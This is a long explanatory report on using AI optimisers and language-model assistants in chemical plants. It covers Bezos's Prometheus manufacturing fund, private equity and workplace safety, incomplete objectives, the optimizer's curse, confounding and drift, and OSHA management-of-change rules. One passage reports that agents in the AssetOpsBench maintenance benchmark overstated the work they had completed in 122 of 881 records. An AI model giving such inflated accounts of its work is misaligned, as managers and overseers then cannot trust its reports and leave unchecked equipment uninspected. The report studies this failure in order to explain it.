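A much larger plan, linked to Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, is known mostly from press reports. On 19 March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks to raise $100 billion for a fund that would buy manufacturers and bring AI into them. The newspaper relied on investor documents and people familiar with the effort, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bezos Seeks $100 Billion to Use AI in Manufacturing, WSJ Says* (2026), and Bezos's spokesperson did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The Los Angeles Times' *Why is Jeff Bezos raising $100 billion to bring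 AI to factories?* adds that the documents described the fund as a "manufacturing transformation vehicle" and that its target sectors included chipmaking, defence and aerospace.

The fund would use technology from Prometheus, an AI company that Bezos runs with the scientist Vik Bajaj. Straight Arrow News' *Jeff Bezos wants $100 billion to push more AI into manufacturing* cites a New York Times report that the fund and Prometheus would belong to the same holding company. Axios' *Jeff Bezos wants to change manufacturing with AI* (2026) likened the plan to a private equity roll-up, in which an investor designs a new way to run companies in an industry, buys many of them and runs them all that way. At the time, Axios could not determine how the fund would be structured, or whether Prometheus would sell its tools only to companies the fund owned.

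In June 2026, Bezos announced that Prometheus had raised $12 billion at a valuation of $41 billion (Hoffman, 2026, *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things*). Its backers included JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, and it had about 150 employees. Bezos and Bajaj would not discuss the plan to own manufacturers, but Hoffman writes that they had been raising money to buy industrial giants or build competitors from scratch.

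At a conference on 17 November 2026, Bezos said that Prometheus would invest in some of the traditional companies that use its tools and share in their gains, according to a Chinese account of the talk, iFeng's *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”* (2026). That could be a much smaller step than the reported fund, since a minority shareholder can only suggest changes that a controlling owner could order. When asked about merging Prometheus with Amazon and his rocket company, Blue Origin, Bezos also said that he had "nothing to announce", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Such A Funny Idea* (2026). As of late November 2026, there was no public sign that the $100 billion fund had closed or bought a company.

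It is also unclear how much the technology would change the running of a factory. Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026) describes tools for work before production, such as prototyping. Bezos's example is a jet engine with 10% more thrust, which he says can take ten years to develop. He also claims that the tools designed analog chips and radios in 12 hours, work that would take months for a team of 10 to 20 people. Prometheus had not given a release date for a product by November.

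A design tool poses a different risk from a plant optimiser. Engineers can test a new valve for months before anyone installs it, which they can't do with a setpoint that changes every few minutes. But if the tests miss a design flaw, every valve made to that design has it. The iFeng article gives a valve bursting under high pressure as an example of what an AI system's mistake could cause in industry.

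Owning factories would also help Prometheus get training data, because a holding company that owned the plants might not need to ask other firms for it. Prometheus creates most of its training data itself and gets some from manufacturers it declines to name. Firms closely guard records of how they make things, and Bezos himself advised them at the November conference not to share data that only they have.

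### Is production safer under private equity?

Economists studied how private equity affects workplace safety well before these AI ventures existed. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021) used the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury records for individual workplaces. They compared the change in injuries at workplaces of listed companies bought by private equity firms with the change at similar workplaces elsewhere. After the buyout, injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 a year per 100 employees relative to the comparison group, or about 11–15% of the rate before the buyout. One explanation they offer is that listed companies neglect safety under pressure to meet short-term profit targets, and that leaving the stock market relieves this pressure.

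This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that private equity always makes work more dangerous. It may not apply to the invented plant, though, which could have been owned by a family and never listed on a stock market. Injury records also consist largely of injuries such as falls, cuts and strained backs. A chemical plant can go for years with few injuries and then have an explosion, so a falling injury rate doesn't show that the risk of a major accident has fallen.

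Bellon's working paper *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?* uses satellite images and official records to compare changes in pollution at US oil and gas firms that came under private equity ownership with changes at other firms in the industry. On average, private equity ownership reduced the use of toxic chemicals by about 70% and carbon dioxide emissions by about 50%. But pollution rose where the owners were unlikely to have to pay for environmental damage.

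Bellon's second finding is probably more useful for predicting how an owner will use an optimiser. The same firms can be cleaner or dirtier depending on who pays for the harm. An owner that expects to pay for an accident has a financial reason to ask for a wider safety margin, even if that raises the energy bill.

### Debt, resale and copying

Some invented numbers help explain the pressures on such an owner. Suppose the plant earns $10 million a year and the private equity firm bought it for eight times that, $80 million, using $50 million of debt and $30 million from its fund. If the value-creation plan adds $1 million to yearly earnings and the next buyer also pays eight times earnings, the plant sells for $88 million. After repaying the $50 million debt, the fund has $38 million before interest and fees, a gain of 27%. Without debt, the gain would have been 10%, and debt magnifies losses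 in the same way.

Small annual savings can also raise the resale price by several times their value. The $13 an hour saved on cooling is about $114,000 a year if the plant never stops. At eight times earnings, that adds roughly $900,000 to the sale price. Putting off maintenance until after the sale can have a similar effect if the next buyer doesn't notice.

Debt can also make an owner more careful. The interest is due whether or not the plant is running, so a long shutdown after a fire could wipe out the fund's stake. Lenders and insurers may insist on inspections for the same reason. However, the fund will usually lose no more than the $30 million it put in, even if an accident does $200 million of damage. The lenders, insurers and neighbours may bear much of the rest.

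An owner that holds the plant longer is more likely to see the consequences. If the lower flow adds a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, the added risk over five years is about 5%. A firm that sells after five years would therefore avoid such an accident about 19 times out of 20, and its record would make the savings look safe. A careful buyer could still find the thin temperature margin during due diligence and offer less, which would give the current owner a reason to fix it before selling.

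Pay can add to the pressure. A plant manager with a bonus for cutting the energy bill gets the money this year, but the added risk lasts as long as the flow stays low. Shares that pay out only when the firm sells the plant give the manager a financial reason to prevent accidents before the sale, but not after it. A bonus for low injury numbers can discourage people from reporting injuries.

Suppose the firm owns 20 such plants and makes the same change at all of them. It would save about $2.3 million a year, which could add $18 million to the plants' total sale price. With the same 1% risk at each plant, and assuming accidents are independent, the chance of at least one serious accident in five years is about 63%. The owner of 20 plants can't expect to sell them all before an accident happens, so it has a much stronger reason to investigate the risk than the owner of one. It can also afford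 specialists that a single plant couldn't, and a near miss at one site can warn the other 19 if somebody passes it on.

However, the plants differ in water temperature, reactor age and what they make, so a flow that keeps one reactor at 79 °C could take another to 84 °C. Engineers at each site have a good chance of noticing this if they treat the change as new, but less if head office sends it as an improvement that has already worked elsewhere.

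## Why can a well-calculated recommendation be unsafe?

An optimiser can solve its equations correctly and still recommend something dangerous, because the equations may not match the real goal or the real plant. The objective may leave out something people care about. The option that looks best may rank first only because of an error in its favour. The model may have learned a pattern that stops holding as soon as somebody acts on it, or the plant may have changed since engineers trained the model. Language models can also make things up.

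### An objective that leaves something out

An optimiser will sacrifice anything its objective leaves out for even a tiny gain in what the objective includes. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a simulated cooling plant for training AI controllers. In one deliberately trivial exercise, the controller chooses how many chillers to run, and its objective leaves out temperature. Chillers use more power than anything else in the plant, so the best policy is to run none. In another exercise, a hard constraint requires at least one chiller, and the best policy is to run exactly one. Both answers are correct, but neither accounts for how warm the building gets.

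Engineers on a real cooling project are unlikely to forget temperature, so the danger comes from factors that are easier to overlook. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports live trials that DeepMind and Google ran at two sites with Trane Technologies, a building management systems provider. The controller cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other, although the paper lists keeping within the constraints among the challenges.

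Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what happens in general when an objective is incomplete. In their model, a person cares about L features of the world, called attributes, and a machine has an objective that covers only J of them, where J is less than L. They make these assumptions:

- The person's utility U (how good the person considers the state of the world) goes up whenever any attribute goes up and the others stay the same.
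- The attributes compete for limited resources. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and C rises with every attribute, so at the limit, more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute has a floor, a value below which it cannot fall.
- The machine keeps improving the same objective as far as it can, and nobody changes the objective along the way.

If the machine ever settles, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, so it would not have settled.

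This may be harmless if the floors are high enough. The paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which it is not. For every level of utility u, the set of states that are possible and at least as good as u must be compact, which here means roughly that going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. At least one omitted attribute must also have a low enough floor. Then, whichever attributes the designer chose for the objective, optimising it for long enough reduces utility to u or below. Since u can be any number, the loss can be arbitrarily large. Conversely, if the compactness condition fails, the machine can pursue some incomplete objective forever without this guaranteed loss.

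Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when all four values are 5. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the system raises those two to about 7.1 each and lowers the others to their minimums. If those minimums are zero, utility is about 14.

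In the paper's simulation, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. A pilot that ends during the rise will therefore look like a success.

At the hypothetical plant, the objective covers energy cost and the constraint covers reactor temperature. Suppose nobody thought about deposits, so the optimiser doesn't account for them when it recommends a lower water flow. The lower flow saves money from the first day, but slow, warm water tends to leave more scale on the jacket walls. Scale insulates the reactor from the water, so the cooling gets slightly worse every month.

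#### When explicit constraints are enough

A constraint raises the minimum value that an attribute can take. If every attribute that the optimiser could trade away has a minimum, and people could accept all of them at their minimums at once, the unlimited loss in the theorem cannot happen. Plant engineers therefore have to think of each attribute, be able to measure or predict it, and choose a limit at which the plant can run every day, because the optimiser will tend to leave the attribute at that limit. The rule about running at least one chiller fails because it limits the number of machines, when people care about the temperature.

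Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that any gain in the objective is a real gain if the machine keeps every omitted attribute exactly where it started and the objective values the remaining attributes as the person does. They admit that this is hard to arrange, since the list of omitted attributes is presumably long and nobody knows all of it. Keeping settings close to past operation, as the optimiser at Suncor does, is a rough substitute, because whatever people forgot to list was at least tolerable under those settings.

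Another remedy is to revise the objective as the plant changes. In the model, a person who regularly updates the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time can guarantee an improvement at each step. This works only if the machine changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates and does not waste resources. If it can waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. A plant could apply this by making a small change and checking what else has changed before making another. A quarterly review would be too infrequent for software that sends new setpoints every few minutes.

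The theorem describes what happens in the limit, and a plant optimiser that adjusts a few settings between fixed bounds may never get near that limit. Many plants also waste energy, so the first energy savings may not make anything else worse. The theorem is a weak guide to how much harm a particular optimiser will do, but it is a good reason for checking what the objective leaves out before measuring how well the optimiser performs.

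Adding more reward terms can also backfire. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, in a simple example, that a small reward for a step towards a goal can stop a machine from pursuing the goal. Reaching the goal earns M, and the step earns M/20. After reaching the goal, the machine has to spend a very long time in a state that earns little, so its average reward is higher if it stays at the step and collects M/20 forever. Similarly, a maintenance planner that gets a little credit for every inspection could keep scheduling inspections of a worn compressor and never schedule the overhaul.

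### The optimiser's curse

Every predicted saving contains some error, and an optimiser that picks the highest prediction tends to pick an option whose saving was overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose this way should expect to be disappointed on average, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors for each option average out to zero. The pattern was already familiar in investment, and the paper cites a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on an apparent bias in revenue estimates for capital projects.

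Take 20 possible changes to a plant. Their true gains have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of $100,000. Engineers estimate each gain with an independent error of the same size, and all the quantities follow the normal bell curve. The estimates vary more than the true gains because they contain both sources of variation:

√(100,000² + 100,000²) ≈ $141,000

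The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the option with the highest estimate appears to be worth about $264,000. Half of the variation in the estimates is real and half is error, so the option is actually worth about $132,000 on average.

The gap grows with the number of options:

| Options compared | The best one looks worth | It is worth, on average |
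|---|---|---|
| 5 | $164,000 | $82,000 |
| 20 | $264,000 | $132,000 |
| 100 | $355,000 | $177,000 |
| 1,000 | $458,000 | $229,000 |

An optimiser may compare many thousands of settings without making the problem thousands of times worse, because similar settings have similar prediction errors. Two flows that differ by 1%, for example, hardly count as separate options.

Picking the option with the highest estimate is still a good way to choose here. It gains $132,000 on average, compared with nothing for a random pick and about $187,000 for a choice made with perfect knowledge. The harm comes from believing the $264,000 estimate, because a company that spends $200,000 to carry out the change will expect to make $64,000 but lose $68,000 on average.

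The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ in true value. If three options have true values one standard deviation of the error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, and the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time. *The Optimizer's Curse* originally gave the disappointment as 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure and attributed the error to a mistake in their simulation. Anyone who relied on the original figures would have underestimated the problem.

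#### How to correct for it

Muehlhauser (2011), in *The optimizer's curse and how to beat it*, describes the usual remedy. Before looking at the estimates, decide what gains are plausible. Then use Bayes' rule to combine this prior belief with each estimate, and choose the option with the best combined value. With bell curves, the calculation is short:

expected gain = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

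w = (variance of true gains) ÷ (variance of true gains + variance of errors)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. In the example above, w is 0.5, which halves every estimate and leaves their order unchanged. The order can change if some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose option A looks worth $200,000 with an error of $200,000, and option B looks worth $120,000 with an error of $50,000. For A, w is 0.2 and the expected gain is $40,000. For B, w is 0.8 and the expected gain is $96,000, so B is the better choice. In a plant, the unreliable estimates are usually for unusual settings with few past records.

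When people don't know what gains are plausible, a hierarchical Bayesian analysis can use the whole group of estimates to work out how much the true gains vary. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post on Columbia University's statistics site, both Smith and Winkler's paper and a separate one published a year later used this approach. A simpler remedy is to measure the chosen option again with new data. The second estimate is right on average because it wasn't used to choose the option.

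The curse also affects safety limits. Suppose the temperature predictions at the invented plant have a standard deviation of 2 °C. At 80 m³/h, the model predicts 79 °C, so the reactor has about a 31% chance of exceeding its 80 °C limit. The chance is probably higher after an optimiser has searched many settings for the cheapest one that passes, because settings are more likely to pass when the model underestimates their temperature. Engineers could enter a limit of 76 °C instead. The optimiser would then propose 90 m³/h, which would add $6 an hour in water costs and reduce the chance of exceeding 80 °C to about 2%.

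#### Acquisition targets

The same arithmetic applies to a buyer that compares companies. Suppose a private equity firm looks at 20 factories. The achievable savings average $1 million a year per factory, with a standard deviation of $500,000, and the firm's estimates have errors with the same standard deviation. On average, the factory with the highest estimate appears able to save about $2.3 million a year but can actually save about $1.7 million. If the firm pays eight times the estimated annual savings, it overpays by about $5 million on average.

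Competition adds a separate effect, the winner's curse. In a sealed-bid auction, the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize's value the most. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* mentions research that applied the idea to oil leases, stock market investments and baseball players. A firm that picks its favourite factory from a list and then outbids its rivals for it is exposed to both effects.

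If the inflated estimate becomes the plant's target, the plant may cut maintenance or safety margins to make up the missing savings. The firm could avoid this by asking engineers who haven't seen the original estimate to make a new one before the firm writes the value-creation plan.

### Mistaking correlation for cause

Suppose the invented plant switches to another product, which runs hotter and has a limit of 95 °C. The feed, the raw material that goes into the reactor, sometimes arrives hot and sometimes cool. The reactor's temperature depends on the feed and on the flow of cooling water in m³/h:

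hot feed: temperature = 110 − 0.3 × flow

cool feed: temperature = 100 − 0.3 × flow

Whether the feed is hot or cool, each extra cubic metre of water an hour cools the reactor by 0.3 °C. The operators know that hot feed needs more water, so they use 60 cubic metres an hour for hot feed, which gives 92 °C, and 40 for cool feed, which gives 88 °C.

The historian stores the water flow and the reactor temperature but not the feed temperature. Its records show 92 °C at a flow of 60 and 88 °C at a flow of 40. A model fitted to these records gives the equation temperature = 80 + 0.2 × flow. Less water appears to make the reactor cooler as well as cheaper to run, so the software recommends a flow of 40 at all times.

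With hot feed, a flow of 40 gives 110 − 12 = 98 °C, three degrees over the limit and ten above the prediction.

A trial may not catch this. If the feed happens to be cool that week, the reactor stays at 88 °C, as the model predicted, and the trial appears to succeed. But the operators would have used a flow of 40 that week anyway, so the advice made no difference. A useful trial has to include conditions in which the advice differs from what people would have done without it. More records of the same kind would not help. A rule that keeps the software close to past operation would not help either, because the plant has run at a flow of 40 many times and the rule would still allow it.

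*The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (2016) defines the problem precisely. At any setting, the confounding error is the average result in the records minus the average result if somebody imposed that setting regardless of circumstances. If hot and cool feed are equally common at the invented plant, the figures are:

| Flow | Average in the records | Average if imposed on both feeds | Confounding error |
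|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 88 °C | 93 °C | −5 °C |
| 60 | 92 °C | 87 °C | +5 °C |

Raising the flow from 40 to 60 cools the reactor by 6 °C on average, but in the records it appears to warm it by 4 °C.

Recording the feed temperature and giving it to the model may not be enough to correct the error. If operators always use a flow of 60 cubic metres an hour for hot feed and 40 for cool feed, the flow and the feed temperature change together, and no model can separate their effects on the reactor temperature from that data. Somebody has to vary the flow while the feed temperature stays the same. With hot feed, for example, a flow of 55 gives 93.5 °C and a flow of 65 gives 90.5 °C. Both temperatures are under the limit, and together they show that each extra cubic metre an hour cools the reactor by 0.3 °C. If engineers choose the flow at random within a safe range, the confounding error is zero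 because the flow no longer depends on the feed temperature.

Experiments can cost a plant money and spoil product. Sadati, Chinnam and Nezhad (2017), in *Observational Data-Driven Modeling and Optimization of Manufacturing Processes*, argue that a plant can use ordinary production records instead if they cover the process well enough, and they applied their method at a tyre manufacturer. Their condition is reasonable, but operators are often the ones who know whether a plant meets it. The invented plant's records might span ten years and still contain no hour with hot feed and a flow of 40.

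Maintenance and staffing records have the same weakness. Technicians service the worst pumps most often, so the records may show frequent servicing alongside frequent breakdowns. Managers may add a fifth operator to shifts they expect to be difficult, and those shifts then have more alarms than shifts with four. A naive model would recommend less servicing and fewer operators. *SCOPE* (2025) describes this as a general difficulty for software that recommends interventions from logs of past work, since the same factors can affect both what people did and how it turned out.

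Automatic control can hide a cause altogether. If a controller adjusts the water flow to keep a reactor at exactly 90 °C, the recorded temperature stays constant while the flow varies, so the water appears to have no effect.

*A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (2026) tests methods that search plant data for causes, using simulated plants where the true causes are known. A typical simulated plant has 20 recorded variables, of which one to four directly cause the outcome, and 200 production batches. The harder versions have faint signals, strong confounding and causes that work only in combination. Each method produces a list of suspected causes for a process engineer. This is a sensible use of the results because the engineer can test them before anyone permanently changes a setpoint.

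### Use outside the training data

A model can be accurate on the machines it was trained on but inaccurate on a new one. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) studied this problem in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* for software that diagnoses faults or predicts when equipment will fail, using 24 public datasets on equipment such as bearings, engines and wind turbines. For most datasets, they tested the models only on machines left out of the training data. For the rest, they tested on whole operating conditions that had been left out.

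In these tests, three published methods with reported accuracies of 99.7–99.9% got only 58–67% right on one set of bearing data. All three confused damage to the inner ring of an unfamiliar bearing with damage to the outer ring. Chen and colleagues could not get the original division of the data, so they may have tested the methods differently from the original papers.

Results for simulated jet engines show how much the error depends on how researchers measure it. Researchers usually cap an engine's remaining life at 125 flights, or cycles, when calculating the error, so an engine with 200 cycles left counts as having 125. With this cap, three of four methods were off by about 14–19 cycles. When Chen and colleagues built the same four methods to predict the true remaining life, they were off by 31–37 cycles. A plant that schedules overhauls from the published figure could underestimate the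 real error by half.

Chen and colleagues also gave AI agents two hours to build a new model for each set of machines. GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, did best, with an average of 43% less error than a simple baseline. It also beat most published methods the team tried. But in 5 of 58 runs, its model did worse than the baseline on the unfamiliar machines or conditions. For two smaller language models that a plant could run on its own computers, this happened in 28% and 33% of runs. The agents couldn't see their scores on the hidden data when they delivered their models, and a plant has no such score when it installs a model.

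#### Drift

The plant can also change while the model stays the same, which engineers call drift. This can happen at the invented plant even if the model receives data about the feed and has learned both formulas correctly. Over two years, scale builds up in the jacket, and each cubic metre of water now cools the reactor by 0.2 °C instead of 0.3. With hot feed and a flow of 60, the model still predicts 92 °C, but the reactor reaches 98 °C. A new pump, a different catalyst or a recalibrated sensor can make a model outdated in a day.

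A change of ownership can alter several things at once. The new owner of the invented plant might buy cheaper feed, raise production and clean the jacket every two years instead of every year. The value-creation plan may include all of these changes, but the software that helped write it learned from records made under the previous owner. Experienced operators may also leave. If they kept the plant cool by always turning up the water for hot feed, the records contain the resulting temperatures but not the operators' reason for adjusting the water.

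The basic defence is to keep comparing predictions with measurements. Random errors fall both above and below the prediction, so if the reactor is warmer than predicted ten days in a row, something has probably changed. Engineers can then withdraw the model, or widen its margins until they have enough new data to retrain it. This comparison reveals a problem only after it has begun. A check on the inputs can act earlier by blocking advice when conditions are unlike the training data, but it has to cover combinations of inputs. Hot feed and a flow of 40 are each normal at the invented plant, so software that checks them one at a time would raise no warning when they occur together.

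Chen and colleagues tested models on new machines and conditions rather than at one plant over several years. Their tests show that models can fail outside the data they were trained on, but not how quickly a working model goes out of date.

### Invented facts and misplaced advice

A language model writes text that is likely to follow from its instructions and documents, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one. An assistant asked for the lowest safe cooling flow at the invented plant might answer "35 m³/h, according to section 4.2 of the manual" when the manual has no section 4.2. The usual remedy is to give the model the real documents and tell it to use only those.

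*DiagFlowBench* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten language models follow troubleshooting flowcharts. It turned 50 flowcharts from a manufacturer into 1,676 conversations between an operator and an assistant. The models were given the whole flowchart and had to name the next step. In half of the conversations, the operator at some point mentioned something the flowchart didn't cover, such as a symptom with no branch. The models were told to decline in that case.

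When something unexpected came up in a conversation, the models rarely made up a step, doing so in 2–9% of cases. Much more often, they named a real step from the flowchart that did not apply, from 16% of the time for the best model to 67% for the worst. This error is harder to catch than an invented step because an operator who looks up the step will find it in the manual. After the unexpected event, the models got the next ordinary step right at most 9% of the time, compared with 70–85% in conversations without such events.

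The models had the most trouble with reports that resembled the wording of the flowchart and did much better with completely unrelated questions. Operators who write in the manual's terms may therefore be more likely to get wrong advice. When Gil de Avalle and colleagues made declining the model's only task, the errors became less common but did not disappear. They recommend a separate check on whether the operator's latest report justifies the proposed step. The conversations were synthetic and none of the models was a current flagship, so the exact error rates may not apply to a plant today.

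*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports a similar gap in a test of control decisions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was correct in 100% of the cases covered by standard procedures but only 41% of the unexpected ones. After further training on the task, it scored 100% overall. This is encouraging, although training examples can only include events that engineers at least partly expect.

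Longer tasks give a model more opportunities to go wrong. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contains 141 maintenance questions about a data centre's chillers and air-handling units, along with 2.3 million sensor readings and 4,200 work orders for answering them. One question asks for a forecast of a chiller's energy use. The correct response is that no forecast is possible, because the chiller was off and its recorded power was zero throughout.

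None of the seven models tested completed more than 70% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best, completing 65% when it could call on specialised agents one step at a time, but only 38% when it had to write the whole plan in advance. The same model can therefore be much less reliable in a different product. According to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026), the failures were concentrated in tasks that involved counting across documents, combining data from several sources, or working out how pieces of equipment are connected.

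Patel and colleagues also reviewed 881 records of the agents' work and found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. For a maintenance manager, this may be worse than an obvious failure. If an assistant checks nine of twelve relief valves but reports that it checked them all, nobody has a reason to look at the other three.

Letting the agents ask for clarification in the middle of a task raised one model's completion rate from 59% to 66%. The models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. The questions also varied widely in difficulty. In additional tests, the agents did almost perfectly on questions from a system already in production, but completed only 27% of tasks about compressor faults on metro trains.

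## Where do people review a recommendation, and what does the law require?

People can stop an unsafe recommendation at eight points, from a buyer's first investigation of a plant to the moment an operator changes a setpoint. US law requires two of these reviews at sites with large amounts of hazardous chemicals: management of change and, for bigger modifications, a safety review before start-up. The EU's AI Act mostly regulates the companies that make the software, and most of its duties apply only if the software counts as high-risk.

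### The review points

At the invented plant, the reviews might look like this (the times are invented too, and no law fixes them):

| Review | Who decides | What they see | Time available | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective and limits | Process engineer and plant manager | Energy target, operating envelope, past records | Weeks | Every proposal beyond the limits they enter |
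| Model validation | Plant engineers, often with the vendor | Predictions compared with records kept out of training | Weeks | Installation of the model |
| Operator acceptance | Operator on shift | Present flow, proposed flow, predicted saving | Minutes | One proposal |
| Management of change | Engineers and managers with authority to sign | A written case for the change and its safety effects | Days or weeks | The change, before anyone makes it |
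| Pre-startup review | Operations, maintenance and safety staff | The finished work, new procedures, training records | Hours or days | Start-up |
| Due diligence | The buyer's deal team and its advisers | Data room, interviews, perhaps a site visit | Weeks | Nothing directly, but they can advise against the deal |
| Investment committee | Senior people at the private equity firm | A memo with a price, a forecast and risks | One meeting | The purchase |
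| Board of the company that owns the plant | Directors, most of whom the new owner picks | Budget, targets, a few safety figures | Part of a quarterly meeting | A target, a budget cut or the whole AI project |

If an engineer enters a limit of 76 °C instead of 80 °C, that limit blocks the proposal for 80 m³/h on every shift, so no operator has to catch it. But engineers set the limits before they see any recommendation, so they have to guess what the software will try. The people who validate the model usually see an average error, and a yearly average can hide large errors in the 20 hottest hours.

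In advisory mode, the operator may be the only person who reviews a particular proposal before it takes effect, despite having the least time and seeing the least. Rejecting the proposal may not settle the matter, because the software can propose the same flow again five minutes later and the operator usually can't change the limits. The reviews don't always happen in the order shown, because the operator should send a proposal outside the operating envelope to management of change before accepting it.

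On the buyer's side, only the board continues its review after the purchase, because the deal team has moved on to another deal and the investment committee has already voted. If the plant can't safely meet its energy target, the plant manager has to tell the board that approved the target.

### How many proposals one operator can check

Suppose the optimiser makes a new recommendation every 5 minutes, or 144 in a 12-hour shift. To check one properly, an operator would look at the feed, the production rate, the recent temperatures and the reason for the change, which might take 10 minutes. Checking all 144 would take 1,440 minutes, twice the length of the shift.

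Even an operator with no other duties could check only half of the software's proposals, before accounting for how fatigue affects the quality of the checks. Operators also answer alarms, take samples and deal with maintenance crews. If that leaves three free hours in a shift, they can check 18 proposals, or one in eight. The software would have to slow down to one proposal every 40 minutes for them to check them all.

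A second operator would double the number of checks but wouldn't make any of them faster. By the end of a 10-minute check, the software has produced two newer proposals, so the operator may approve a flow that suited the plant when the check began but no longer does.

The figure of 144 is a worst case. In a steady plant, most proposals barely differ from the last one, and an operator can accept a change from 90.0 to 90.2 m³/h in less than ten minutes. The software could show only changes above a certain size, which would make the workload manageable but let a series of small changes through unseen.

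Formal safety studies take far longer. Before a hazardous process starts up, US employers must do a process hazard analysis, which studies what could go wrong and how to control it. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, estimates in its *Supporting Statement for the Information Collection Requirements* (2026) that this takes 236 hours of staff time for a new, complex site. The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, told OSHA that its estimates were too low. In the council's survey of 18 member companies, an analysis of the most complex processes took 32 days on average, and at least one company reported 180 days. A team must update the analysis at least every five years. Software that gives advice every 5 minutes makes about 526,000 recommendations in that time, so the team can only study the range of settings the software may choose from.

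### Management of change in US law

The US rule is the process safety management standard, 29 CFR 1910.119. OSHA issued it in 1992 to prevent chemical accidents or limit their consequences, according to OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). It applies to sites with more than certain quantities of hazardous chemicals. OSHA's inspection programme for these sites generally starts at 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid, and at as little as 100 pounds for some chemicals, according to the National Law Review's *OSHA Updates Its Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals Instruction*. OSHA estimates that about 9,100 establishments have to comply, excluding those in California, Delaware and New Jersey, which already had similar rules. The invented plant is assumed to be one of the 9,100.

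Paragraph (l) of the standard requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities if the change affects a covered process. Before any such change, the employer has to address:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- changes to the operating procedures
- how long the change will last
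- who has to authorise it

The Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule, *Management of change* in the Code of Federal Regulations, contains the same list, and so does Washington State's, *Management of change* in the Washington Administrative Code. The employer must also inform affected workers of the change and train them before the changed process starts up, and must update the safety information and operating procedures.

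The technical basis for the lower cooling flow would be a calculation showing that 80 m³/h removes enough heat at the highest production rate and with the warmest incoming water. An engineer could use the optimiser's predictions in this calculation, but the optimiser's recommendation alone is not a technical basis. The safety assessment would have to consider what happens if a pump fails when the reactor is already at 79 °C instead of 74 °C. The standard relies on documented management controls and sets few specific engineering requirements, so the quality of the assessment depends heavily on who writes it.

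Employers don't need this review for a "replacement in kind", which the standard defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification, such as an identical pump swapped in for a worn one. A lower setpoint replaces nothing, so the exemption doesn't fit it. A retrained model is a harder case, because it can have the same name and screen as the old one but give different advice. A non-mandatory appendix to OSHA's standard lists revisions to computer programs among equipment changes, so a retrained model would be hard to call a replacement in kind in closed-loop mode. The argument is weaker in advisory mode, where the software isn't connected to the valve.

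The standard also requires a pre-startup safety review for new facilities, and for modified ones if the modification is significant enough to change the process safety information. Reviewers confirm that the equipment matches its design, that adequate procedures are in place, that workers have been trained and that the change has gone through management of change. A larger pump could trigger this review, but a new setting usually won't, so an optimiser can substantially change how a plant runs without anyone having to inspect the plant first.

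#### A new setpoint inside the operating envelope

Employers must record safe upper and lower limits for flows, temperatures and similar quantities. OSHA's guidelines let operators adjust the process within the established limits and call for management of change outside them. Suppose the invented plant's approved range for cooling water is 60–120 m³/h, and the optimiser proposes 80. On this reading of the guidelines, the operator can enter 80 without a review, as with any other routine adjustment.

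However, the same guidelines count changes in operating conditions "to improve yield or quality" as changes in process technology, and those are roughly the changes an optimiser makes. The best way to reconcile the two passages is probably to review the decision to let software set the flow, but not each individual setting. The engineers who approved 60–120 may have assumed that the plant would run below 85 only for an hour or two, at low production, but an optimiser could keep it there all year.

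A flow inside the approved range can also break another limit. At 70 m³/h, for example, the predicted reactor temperature is too high.

#### Many small steps

If software cuts the flow by 2% a day, the flow falls from 100 to below 70 m³/h in 18 days. No single cut looks like a modification to the plant. The rule doesn't exempt a change for being small, but it also doesn't require employers to add small changes together. The insurer AXA XL calls recognising a change one of the more basic problems in managing change in *Replacement in Kind* (2020).

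One solution is for engineers to review a range of setpoints once and record the conditions they assumed. They might approve 90–100 m³/h for one product at normal production. The plant then compares every new setpoint with that range rather than with yesterday's flow, so the same limit applies to eighteen small cuts as to one large one. The requirement to state how long a change will last also helps. If the engineers approve a six-week trial, the flow should return to 100 m³/h afterwards unless somebody justifies keeping it lower.

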